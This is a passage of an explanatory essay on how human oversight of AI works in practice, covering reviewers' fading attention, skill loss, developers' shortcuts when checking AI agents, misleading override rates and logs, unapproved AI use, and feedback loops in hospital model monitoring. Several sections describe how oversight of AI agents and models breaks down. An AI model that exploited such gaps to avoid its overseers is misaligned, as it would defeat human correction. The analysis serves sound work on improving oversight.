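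In laboratory experiments, people's unaided performance can fall within minutes of using AI, though these experiments probably don't measure lost skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed the AI without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for the control group. This comparison was flawed because the researchers dropped anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could pass that filter by asking the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

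A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so the AI group had more likely practised less or stopped trying as hard. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, well above people who never had it.

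Other experiments have had mixed results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis of studies in which people did better while using generative AI, but once access ended they had no advantage and sometimes did worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues that found neither a later loss nor a lasting gain.

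Some users may learn from the tool. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *UPSKILLING OF OPTICAL DIAGNOSIS PERFORMANCE OVER TIME WITH COMPUTER ASSISTED DIAGNOSIS USE*, looked at 2,855 polyps that doctors at a Montreal hospital had classified by eye, with or without AI, before the laboratory result came back. The odds of a correct classification rose by 3.4% a month with AI and by 1.1% a month without it, though the second increase was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the doctors became more skilled. They may instead have got better at using the tool, and 12 of the 30 doctors never used it, so the unaided results come partly from different people. Still, unaided accuracy showed no sign of falling over four years.

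### Fading attention

An insurance handler can stop checking AI drafts closely even though she still has the skill to catch mistakes. If she reads 50 drafts a day and the model errs on 10% of them, she meets about five mistakes daily. At an error rate of 1%, she meets about one every two days, and reading the other 99 drafts closely changes nothing. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says clinicians may become less watchful when AI rarely errs, and so miss the few errors that occur. It calls this likely result a vigilance decrement, and it is one route to automation bias. Teaching the handler more about insurance wouldn't help much, because she would already recognise the mistake if she looked.

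High volume makes this worse. In Cyprus Mail's *Businesses urged to rethink human oversight as AI takes on finance tasks* (2026), the market research firm IDC warns that some staff overseeing AI in invoicing, payments and accounting become overloaded and miss alerts, while others approve decisions without proper scrutiny because the system has run smoothly for so long. In IDC's survey, 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed only exceptions or kept a person involved in most decisions.

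That figure combines two different risks. A reviewer who checks only the cases in which the AI reported low confidence never sees its confident mistakes, however alert she is. If she checks most decisions, those mistakes are included, but she may overlook them among hundreds of correct ones. The survey covered how firms organise review, not how many errors reviewers missed, so the warning about attention is IDC's judgement.

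Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that measured attention more directly. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when polyp-detection software was running, and in the other, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Drawing on this research, they suggest that the result of their own Polish study arose because doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it. If they are right, the study is mostly about attention, which could plausibly change within three months even if skill could not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that pilots' minds also wander more under automation.

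Fading attention is a particular problem for tests at launch. In the mammography and Pakistan experiments described earlier, wrong advice was common. A launch test with errors that frequent measures how well a fresh reviewer catches mistakes when she meets one every few minutes. It is a poor guide to her catch rate on a Friday afternoon in the third month, when she hasn't seen a wrong draft since Wednesday. Attention presumably also recovers faster than skill, for example after an embarrassing letter reaches a customer, so two tests a week apart could give different results.

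### Overseeing an agent that takes many steps

According to Cyprus Mail, IDC expects finance departments to move gradually from checking transactions to designing and monitoring automated processes. But the reviewer's task changes as soon as the organisation switches on an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions.

In the claims office, an AI agent might open the policy, ask the customer for a missing invoice, calculate the payment and write the letter. Suppose it opens last year's policy by mistake. It can still do every later step correctly and write a consistent, well-argued letter. The handler will find the mistake only if she checks which policy the agent opened, something she never had to do when she assembled the file herself. The insurer can't infer from her catch rate on single drafts how often she would do this.

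Software developers were among the first to work this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers were describing their own work, and may have been less careful in practice than they said.

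The users rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and those who looked at its logs tended to skim them. When they noticed a mistake partway through, some tried to redirect the agent, failed, and had to start again. They did most of their checking afterwards, and how closely they checked depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

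Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts in these later reviews. Developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer, for example, shipped a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month.

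Each shortcut saves time but leaves particular errors uncaught. Checking the plan won't show whether the agent departed from it. Tests help only if they cover what the customer wanted, and an agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding in the tests it writes. The last shortcut is probably the riskiest, because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to spot a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these practices as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone could review, not as laziness. Developers told them that code they hadn't written themselves was harder to understand, and that they had to review everything again each time the agent made a correction.

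Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this arrangement makes reviewers less capable as well as making their reviews worse. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users get tired of the requests and approve them without much thought. They lose track of what the agent is doing, and because they no longer do the work, they also lose the knowledge they would need to step in. The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility of a feedback loop in which careless approvals reinforce bad behaviour, since developers commonly train models on human feedback.

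Developers describe skimming and losing touch with the code, but there is less support for the claim that oversight erodes their ability. That claim relies on research into older automation and other uses of AI, and on users' own accounts, rather than on measurements of agent users over time. The interview study isn't independent support either, because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers.

The developers interviewed were also still partly in the loop, because they put much of their effort in before the agent started. They restricted what it could delete, drafted plans with it, and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test. The small pieces were probably one reason they felt able to skip live monitoring. An insurer could similarly set in advance which policy database the agent may open, which would prevent the error in the example without anyone having to notice it. But this protection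 depends on people anticipating the failure and on tasks staying small. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for research on longer and more complex tasks, where a final check has to cover far more.

### How junior staff learn to judge

The senior handler in the claims office can recognise a bad refusal because she spent years deciding simple claims and having someone correct her. Those simple claims are the obvious ones to give to AI. A junior who starts after the tool arrives may spend her first year approving AI drafts of the kind of decision she has never made herself.

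A randomised trial suggests that programmers may learn less when they work with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete a task using a programming library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. All of them could search the web. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

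The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code is wrong. Reviewers of AI-written code have to do something similar. Developers without AI ran into more errors of their own, and The Decoder reports that this apparently helped them understand the core concepts. The trial covered one short task with a quiz immediately afterward, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up within a month.

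The way a beginner uses AI seems to matter as much as whether she uses it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI help. The students did better during practice but then did worse than a control group that had no AI help. A version designed to tutor them largely removed the harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when each request cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The paper suggests delaying the AI's answer or offering partial hints. In a claims office, this could mean that a junior records her own decision before she sees the AI's draft.

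There is also some evidence of lasting benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result.

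*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used a much larger set of records, following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a competitive programming site for practice and contests, with no enforced restriction on AI. Users whose records showed a stronger signature of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of these, the university contest ICPC, those whose records shifted more towards that signature tended to perform better without AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for an elite contest selects for people who used AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. The data are observational, but they illustrate a difficulty for employers, since two people can submit equally good AI-assisted work and have very different skills.

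Failure to learn is also harder to notice than loss of skill. *AI as Teammate* points out that when an experienced person declines, earlier assessments show that she used to do better. A junior who never learned has no such record. The insurer cannot easily wait to see whether its juniors learn, because it relies on senior handlers to decide the correct answers for its test cases and will eventually have to promote their successors from among those juniors.

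Some organisations already treat this as part of oversight. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and aviation, and included whether workforce capability can be sustained among eight dimensions for assessing a company's use of AI in software engineering. This is hard to measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption mostly capture people using skills they already have, while controlled studies can observe learning but only on a small scale. The insurer's figures do not distinguish a junior who approves 50 good drafts a day from a senior handler who does the same.

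## What usage records reveal about the user

The insurer's software already stores when the claims handler opened each draft, which pages of the file she looked at, what she changed and when she signed. These logs cost little to keep and cover every case, but they aren't enough to calculate her catch rate or false override rate. Both rates depend on whether each draft was right, and the logs contain only what she did with it.

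### The same override rate from different reviewers

The handler's *override rate* is the share of all drafts that she changes, rightly or wrongly. If e is the model's error rate, d her catch rate and f her false override rate, as in the formula for the final error, then

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

Two handlers can have the same logged override rate but very different error rates. The earlier handler, who corrects 60 of the model's 100 mistakes in 1,000 drafts and spoils 18 good drafts, has an override rate of 7.8%, and 5.8% of her letters go out wrong. A colleague who changes 7.8% of his drafts at random, without reading them, fixes about 8 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoils about 70 of the 900 correct ones, so 16.2% of his letters go out wrong. If nobody had reviewed the drafts, 10% would have been wrong.

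Few people review at random, but many different patterns of review produce an override rate of 7.8%. If all 78 overrides fell on wrong drafts, the insurer would send 22 wrong letters, and if they all fell on correct drafts, it would send 178. Each override either removes an error or adds one, so the final error rate is e + (override rate) − 2ed, where e is the share of drafts that are wrong and d is the share of those that the reviewer overrides. The log doesn't record d, so the final error rate can't be calculated from e and the override rate alone.

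If the insurer has a reliable figure for the model's error rate, it can use a handler's override rate to set limits on how accurate their reviewing could be. When 10% of drafts are wrong, a handler who overrides 1% of drafts can't be catching more than a tenth of the mistakes, and one who overrides 30% must be wrongly overriding at least 22% of the correct drafts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends this comparison and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion holds only over enough cases. If the model errs 1% of the time, a batch of 50 drafts has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case the handler should sign them all.

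Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The handler's override rate would fall from 7.8% to 4.9% if the model's error rate halved and she stayed as careful as before, or if the model stayed the same and her catch rate dropped from 60% to 31%. The insurer would send 39 wrong letters per 1,000 in the first case and 87 in the second.

### Time, edits and other traces

Other logged signals have the same weakness, though some are more useful than others.

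| Signal in the log | What it could indicate | What else would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High acceptance rate | The handler signs without checking | The drafts are good, or changing one takes extra paperwork |
| Little time per case | She skims | The claims are simple, or she checks them outside the tool |
| Heavy edits | The drafts are poor | She prefers her own wording |
| Evidence opened | She compared the draft with the file | She clicked through, or read the wrong page |
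| Frequent escalation | She knows her limits | She wants to avoid blame, or the cases are hard |
| Few reports about the tool | It works well | Reporting is a chore, or nobody reads the reports |

Review time is most informative when it is too short for a real review. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts cases from armed conflict in which officers approved an AI system's targeting outputs after as little as twenty seconds, spent mainly confirming a demographic characteristic. Nobody could have examined the basis for a target in that time. A long review time proves much less, since the handler may have been doing something else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, but the median can miss extra time spent on hard cases. A handler who spends 40 seconds on each of 45 easy claims and twenty minutes on each of five hard ones has the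 same median as someone who spends 40 seconds on every claim.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on clinicians who override AI recommendations, treats edits as the richest signal. An edit shows what the person wanted and how far the draft was from it, while a rejection alone doesn't show what they would have preferred. If the handler changes a payment from £900 to £850, the draft was probably close. The number of edits doesn't show how close it was, because she might rewrite a hundred words to make a letter kinder but change only one to turn a payment into a refusal.

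Records of what evidence a user opened can mislead, most obviously when the activity has nothing to do with the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the experiment, described earlier, in which programmers confidently missed silent defects because they ran generic checks. These programmers would have looked diligent in their logs. But an experienced handler who knows the policy by heart might open nothing and still be right.

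How often a handler escalates depends on the tool as well as on the person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. If the insurer switched tools and its seniors received a third more referrals, the handlers' behaviour might not have changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists escalation behaviour alongside interviews as evidence of whether a review role is ceremonial. The interviews matter because a handler who never escalates may have learned that nobody answers. The same work points out that a log can contain a rejection even though the rejected action went ahead, if nothing connects the review to the step that carries out the action.

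Reports from users come from an unrepresentative few. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Appeals from claimants have a similar problem. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences, so it recommends also testing whether they can use the procedure and checking how many objections succeed. It also warns that a high rate of corrections does not prove good oversight, and that someone needs to read actual cases.

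Reading even a few cases helps a great deal. In the example, 60 of the careful handler's 78 overrides were right, compared with about 8 of the random reviewer's 78. A senior colleague who reread twenty overrides from each would expect to agree with about fifteen of the careful handler's and two of the random reviewer's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements too, and asking reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. The audit is probably more useful, because reviewers who must always give a reason can soon start pasting in the same phrase.

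### Why a clinician overrides

Rereading cases can establish whether an override was right, but someone deciding what to do about it also needs to know why it happened. Singh and colleagues take up this question in the care of chronic illness, citing a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They think each override carries information about the patient, the recommendation or the clinician, provided someone can work out which, although people usually read such rates as a failure of the alerts.

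Singh and colleagues give the example of a 67-year-old with heart failure. An AI system recommends that the patient's primary care clinician start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines recommend and that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If the clinic earns a fee for each service, the referral generates billable visits, spares the clinician some perceived liability and carries no penalty for the delay. Under a contract that rewards reaching a health target quickly, the delay hurts the clinic, so the same override needs a different explanation. Singh and colleagues expect payment to influence these decisions slowly, by affecting whether the clinic ever sets up the pharmacist support and monitoring it needs to start such drugs itself. They don't assume that clinicians think about payment with each patient.

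Skill can also explain why a user accepts or declines a recommendation. In a hypothetical example, three clinicians receive the same recommendation to start a drug. Clinician A, an experienced doctor, checks kidney function and potassium and accepts. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, agrees with the guideline but has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient. Clinician C, also early in her career, accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A simple count would show two clinicians in favor of the drug and one against. But B doesn't disagree with the recommendation, and C's acceptance is nearly uninformative because she would probably have accepted a bad one too.

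In the claims example, a draft's chance of being right rises from 90% to almost 96% after the careful handler accepts it, but stays at 90% after the random reviewer does. However, a 95% acceptance rate does not by itself identify a Clinician C, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 95% of recommendations if 95% of them were right. Singh and colleagues can say that C isn't thinking because she is their hypothetical example.

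They write the chance that a clinician prefers her own action a′ to the recommendation r as

P(a′ ≻ r | s, c, κ)

where s is the patient's condition, c is the organisational setting, including how it gets paid, and κ is the clinician's skill at the recommended action. An ordinary log holds r, sometimes a′, and part of s. It has nothing on κ, and within a single organisation c hardly varies, so nobody can estimate its effect there.

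A clinician may also override a recommendation for reasons other than payment or skill. She may know something missing from the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking her tablets. Or the clinician may have the same facts and disagree, have no time to explain a new drug, or have to follow a clinic rule that a cardiologist must sign off. Singh and colleagues would infer the reason from what the clinician did instead, her past overrides, what skilled colleagues do with the same recommendation, and any reason she gave, which they treat as a noisy label. For instance, if experienced doctors overrode the recommendation 15% of the time and new nurse practitioners 80%, lack of skill would be a more likely explanation than a bad recommendation.

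The distinction matters most when the AI learns from its users. If 35 of 50 clinicians override the drug because they feel unsure of themselves, a system that counts every clinician's choice equally will stop recommending it. Overrides then disappear, and the falling override rate looks like an improvement. The proposed remedy gives more weight to skilled clinicians. But it judges skill partly by agreement with the system's existing conclusions, and it would amplify any bad habit that skilled clinicians share. Singh and colleagues therefore want to check the result against patient outcomes, which requires separating the effect of a decision from how ill the patient was to begin with.

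Their framework came out of a single deployment, the figures in these examples are illustrative, and they have not yet published a validation. The framework gives good reasons to doubt a simple reading of overrides, but it can't show how common each one is.

### What NIST found about monitoring users

There may be little other research to draw on. Rao and colleagues base their NIST report on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts. They sort monitoring after release into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact.

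Rao and colleagues suggest that this category is relatively underexplored. It had a wider range of challenges than the others and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. This evidence is indirect, and they say only that it "could signal" a gap. The comments depend on who attended the workshop. The researchers also found papers partly by following citations from an initial set of 23, so they may have missed relevant work that human-computer interaction researchers published under other headings.

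One gap in usage records is intent, since Anthropic's usage analysis tool, Clio, cannot definitively establish what a user wanted from a request. Another is behaviour, and one participant asked how to document the ways people change through using a system. Organisations also lack information about who their users are, which matters because the stakes of using a tool differ between a child and a doctor. Participants thought organisations should think harder about telemetry, the usage data that software sends back automatically. Rao and colleagues add that there is too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time.

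Better use of telemetry would help with some of this, for example by showing that handlers stop opening policy documents after their second month. But it would not produce a catch rate, and none of the listed gaps refers to one. The category's guiding question is whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality, so even the part of monitoring that concerns people is mostly about the system.

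### Work that leaves no record

Everything so far assumes that the work passes through the insurer's software. A handler could instead paste a claim into a chatbot on her phone, ask whether the software's draft is right, and override it on the chatbot's advice. The log would record the override as hers, so a reviewer might credit her with a careful correction or blame her for the chatbot's mistake. A workshop participant told NIST that not knowing who uses which systems, including on personal devices, makes monitoring difficult.

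*Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved. Estimates of how common it is depend on the question asked. ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* reported in September 2026 on a Deloitte survey in which 31% of British workers said they used generative AI without their employer's knowledge, though it is unclear whether that means all workers or only the 63% who had used it for work. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* gives a US figure from the software company Zapier, which found that 26% of 1,005 workers at larger companies had used a personal device or account to reach a tool that their employer restricted. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports a much higher figure from Microsoft research that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited, in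 which 71% of UK employees had at some point used an unapproved tool at work.

Some staff also hide their use of approved tools. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 57% of employees in a 47-country study admitted concealing how they use AI. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page reports that 58% of employees in the same study intentionally use AI at work. The 57% is presumably a share of those users, since otherwise almost all of them would be hiding their use.

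Some doctors use AI at work without their employer's encouragement. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British GPs. A quarter had used generative AI in their practice. Of those users, 71% had used ChatGPT and 27% had asked a tool to suggest diagnoses. Only 11% of all the GPs surveyed said an employer had encouraged such use, but many GPs are partners in their own practices, so a lack of encouragement doesn't make the use covert. The few GPs whose employers had banned the tools were more likely to use them than the rest, perhaps because employers impose bans where they notice a lot of use. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* found that 36 of the 54 hospital doctors who responded at one US institution used AI in clinical work without institutional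 endorsement, mostly through a specialised medical tool.

Staff have reasons to hide their AI use. In the Deloitte survey, 64% worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* adds that people may fear looking lazy or regard AI as cheating. Others avoid the official tool for practical reasons. Among Zapier's respondents who used personal accounts for work, 53% preferred the interface of their own tools and 39% said getting an employer's tool was too slow or difficult. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors who used mainly ChatGPT, on personal accounts and private devices, for tasks including second opinions and paperwork. The researchers argue against relying on prohibition alone, because these tools also fill gaps in what hospitals provide. For the insurer, closer logging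 of the official tool could lead staff to do more of the checking on their phones.

### When staff know what the employer counts

People also change what they do inside the official tool once they know a number matters. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Both apply to override rates and review times, which organisations can count because the software already stores them.

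Amazon employees informally built a ranking called KiroRank that tracked how many tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, each colleague used. Some staff then ran AI agents on pointless tasks to raise their rank, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon withdrew the ranking in May 2026, and Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* quotes a senior vice president asking people not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The company also aimed to have more than 80% of its developers use AI every week.

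Amazon officially kept token counts out of performance reviews, but an employee says in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* that managers looked at them and that this created "perverse incentives". So a measure can distort behaviour without a formal reward if staff believe someone is watching it. Amazon now tracks AI-written code that proves useful, which is harder to fake than tokens. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that in October the company was still warning engineers that targets for AI metrics can drive up costs.

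Amazon's staff inflated their use of AI. The claims handler would have to fake her checking, which is easier. If the insurer requires two minutes per file, she can leave the file open while she does something else. If it requires her to open the policy, she can open it without reading it. An override quota could do more damage. Suppose the insurer sets the quota at 7.8% of drafts because it decides that good reviewers override that many, and the vendor then supplies a model that errs on only 1%. A handler who catches every mistake still has to change 68 correct drafts per 1,000 to reach the quota, so the insurer sends 68 wrong letters instead of the ten the model would have produced alone. If the log counts rewording as an override, she could avoid the harm by rewording correct letters, but then the override rate would not measure errors.

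The insurer could keep these numbers out of appraisals and use them only to choose which files a senior colleague rereads. That would work only if the handlers believed it, and Amazon's experience suggests they might not. Planted errors are harder to game because handlers don't know which drafts contain them, but both planted errors and logs raise privacy objections.

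## Separating the model's effect from the user's

Since logs can't show whether a user's decision was right, an organisation may track results instead. A hospital can count the patients who come back, and an insurer can count successful appeals. These counts measure the model and the user together, so a worse count doesn't show which one failed, and the count can stay steady even while one is failing badly. Predictions are the hardest to assess this way, because a user who acts on a prediction changes the outcome that would have tested it.

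### How treatment hides a model's errors

Suppose a hospital's model estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days. It gives 1,000 patients a risk of 40%, and 400 of them would return without extra care. A follow-up appointment halves the risk. Clinicians trust the model and book appointments for 800 of the patients. Of those 800, 160 return, along with 80 of the 200 who had no appointment. The total is 240, or 24%, so the model appears to overestimate the risk even though its estimate of the risk without extra care was correct.

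A year later, the model still gives similar patients a risk of 40%, but their true risk without an appointment has risen to 50%. The clinicians are busier, or trust the model less, and book appointments for only 400 of the 1,000. Of those 400, 100 return, and so do 300 of the other 600. The total is 400, as the model predicted, so the model looks accurate even though it underestimates the risk without an appointment.

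If r is the risk without treatment, t the share of patients who get treatment, and h the fraction of the risk that treatment removes, then

observed rate = r(1 − ht)

| True risk without treatment | Share treated | Share who return | How a prediction of 40% looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 24% | Too high |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | Accurate |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | Too high, although it is too low |

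The hospital can find t in its records. If it also knew h, it could work out r, but it rarely knows how well a treatment works on its own patients.

Looking only at the patients who had no appointment, since nothing altered their outcomes, also fails if clinicians choose whom to treat. Suppose the first group of 1,000 contained 500 frail patients with a 60% risk and 500 sturdier ones with a 20% risk, which still averages 40%. Clinicians can see who is frail, so they book appointments for all 500 frail patients and 300 of the others. Only sturdy patients remain untreated, 20% of them return, and the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk.

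Acting on the wrong reading can hurt patients. If engineers retrain the model on the observed rate of 24%, it will predict a 24% risk for the next similar group. If clinicians then book appointments only for patients with a predicted risk above 30%, nobody in that group gets one, and 40% come back.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, the sepsis warning system TREWS. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often. How readily clinicians responded also depended on their previous experience with the system. The share of patients they treat can therefore change while the patients and the model stay the same.

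### Monitoring only the untreated patients

Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, asked when a hospital can safely monitor only the patients who received standard care. They used a chart that, roughly speaking, adds up the gaps between predictions and outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They then simulated clinicians with three levels of trust in the model:

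- With no trust, treatment had nothing to do with the prediction.
- With calibrated trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk.
- With over-trust, nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk got treatment and nearly everyone below it did not.

The effect of trust on how soon the alarm came depended on which patients' true risks had changed most. If they were the patients at highest risk, more trust delayed the alarm substantially, because over-trusting clinicians treat almost all of those patients and so leave almost none in the group that the hospital monitors. If they were patients at both ends of the risk scale, more trust made little difference and may even have brought the alarm forward.

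Retraining the model also delayed alarms. After a large change, the typical alarm came 80 patients later than it did for a model that was not retrained. After a small change, the alarm sounded less than half the time, often because retraining had already repaired the model, so a late alarm is not always a bad sign.

Feng and colleagues show that monitoring untreated patients can work if either of two assumptions holds. The first, *conditional exchangeability*, is that treated and untreated patients with the same prediction would have fared alike without treatment. The frail patients violate this assumption unless the hospital records frailty and accounts for it. The second, *time-constant selection bias*, is that the gap between the untreated patients' return rate and the whole group's true risk stays the same over time, even if clinicians act on information missing from the record. In the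 example, 20% of untreated patients return and the true risk for the whole group is 40%, a gap of 20 points. If the untreated rate later rises to 30% and the gap has not changed, the risk for the whole group must have risen to 50%.

Alert clinicians can break the second assumption. If they notice that the model has begun to underrate some patients, they may rely more on their own impressions and treat more of the patients it gets wrong. Treating these patients protects them but removes the evidence of the model's failure from the monitored group. When Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians changing their habits at the moment the model failed, the chance of detecting the failure dropped by 30%. They consider this exact timing unlikely because clinicians would have to recognize the failure immediately.

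Even a correct alarm doesn't show what caused the change. Feng and colleagues ran their method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change began that May. By then the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered who was having surgery, and infection may have affected patients' health. Someone still had to investigate which of these was responsible.

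### Corrections and their assumptions

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues later used simulated predictions of hospital readmission to compare six ways of correcting for treatment. Each way paired one of three checks with one of two sources of data. A hospital could check the model's predictive values (how often its "will return" and "won't return" labels are right) for all patients, check them separately for named subgroups, or check whether the predicted risks are more extreme than the true ones in any subgroup. The data could come from ordinary records or from a study that assigns follow-up appointments at random.

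The corrections for predictive values use weights. If a kind of patient has a one-in-five chance of going untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts five times. This requires *positivity*, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If clinicians treat all frail patients, there are no untreated ones to count.

| What the hospital checks | Assumptions with random treatment | Assumptions with ordinary records |
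|---|---|---|
| Predictive values, overall or by subgroup | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability, after a preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments |
| Over-extreme risks in any subgroup | None of these | Conditional exchangeability |

A hospital can't confirm conditional exchangeability from its own records, because they don't show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Positivity is more likely to fail as the model gets more accurate.

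Uncorrected monitoring was the fastest method when the model got worse for everyone, partly because successful treatment had already made the model look worse before anything went wrong. In other situations it was among the slowest. Of the corrected methods, checking whether predicted risks were too extreme detected failures most reliably, though the result is harder to interpret than an accuracy figure. Compared with using ordinary records, randomizing treatment sped up detection when the change affected outcomes for patients with a follow-up appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without one, because ordinary records contained more of those patients.

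These results all come from simulations in which clinicians follow rules the researchers wrote. The corrections also aim to recover the accuracy of the model alone, so even a hospital that applied them perfectly would not learn whether its clinicians were using the predictions well.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A claims handler's decision does not change whether a claim was valid, so the insurer avoids the problem of treatment. But her decision does affect whether anyone finds out, because claimants appeal against refusals and keep quiet about payments they should not have received.

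Suppose that in her 58 wrong letters she refuses 30 valid claims and pays 28 invalid ones. If half the wrongly refused claimants appeal successfully, the insurer learns of 15 mistakes. She then becomes more lenient, wrongly refusing only 10 claims but wrongly paying 90. Her errors rise from 58 to 100, while successful appeals fall from 15 to 5.

Statisticians call it the *selective labels problem* when a decision determines which cases get a label saying what the right answer was. Medicine has an older version called *verification bias*. Doctors usually take a biopsy only when a test or a colleague gives them reason to. If an AI tool clears a scan and the radiologist agrees, nobody takes a biopsy, and a cancer that both missed does not count against either. If the radiologist distrusts the tool and orders biopsies for some patients whose scans it cleared, she may find cancers that it missed,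 so the same model can look worse with a more sceptical user.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests that need few confirmed outcomes. One kind of test checks for a change in the patients. It needs no confirmed outcomes, but it cannot show whether the model's errors have increased. Another kind checks for a drop in the model's accuracy. It needs some confirmed outcomes, and if it uses only those that happen to become visible, its results will also reflect the user's influence over them.

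### Updates that upset users' habits

Sometimes results get worse because the user's checks no longer match the model's mistakes. Suppose the claims handler has learned that the model misreads storm damage. She checks those drafts closely, skims the rest, and catches 60 of the 100 mistakes in 1,000 drafts. The vendor then fixes the storm problem and halves the error rate, but the 50 remaining mistakes are in theft claims, which she has never had reason to check closely, and she catches none of them. If she spoils 2% of correct drafts both before and after the fix, the number of wrong letters rises from 58 to 69, even though the model has improved and she works as she did before.

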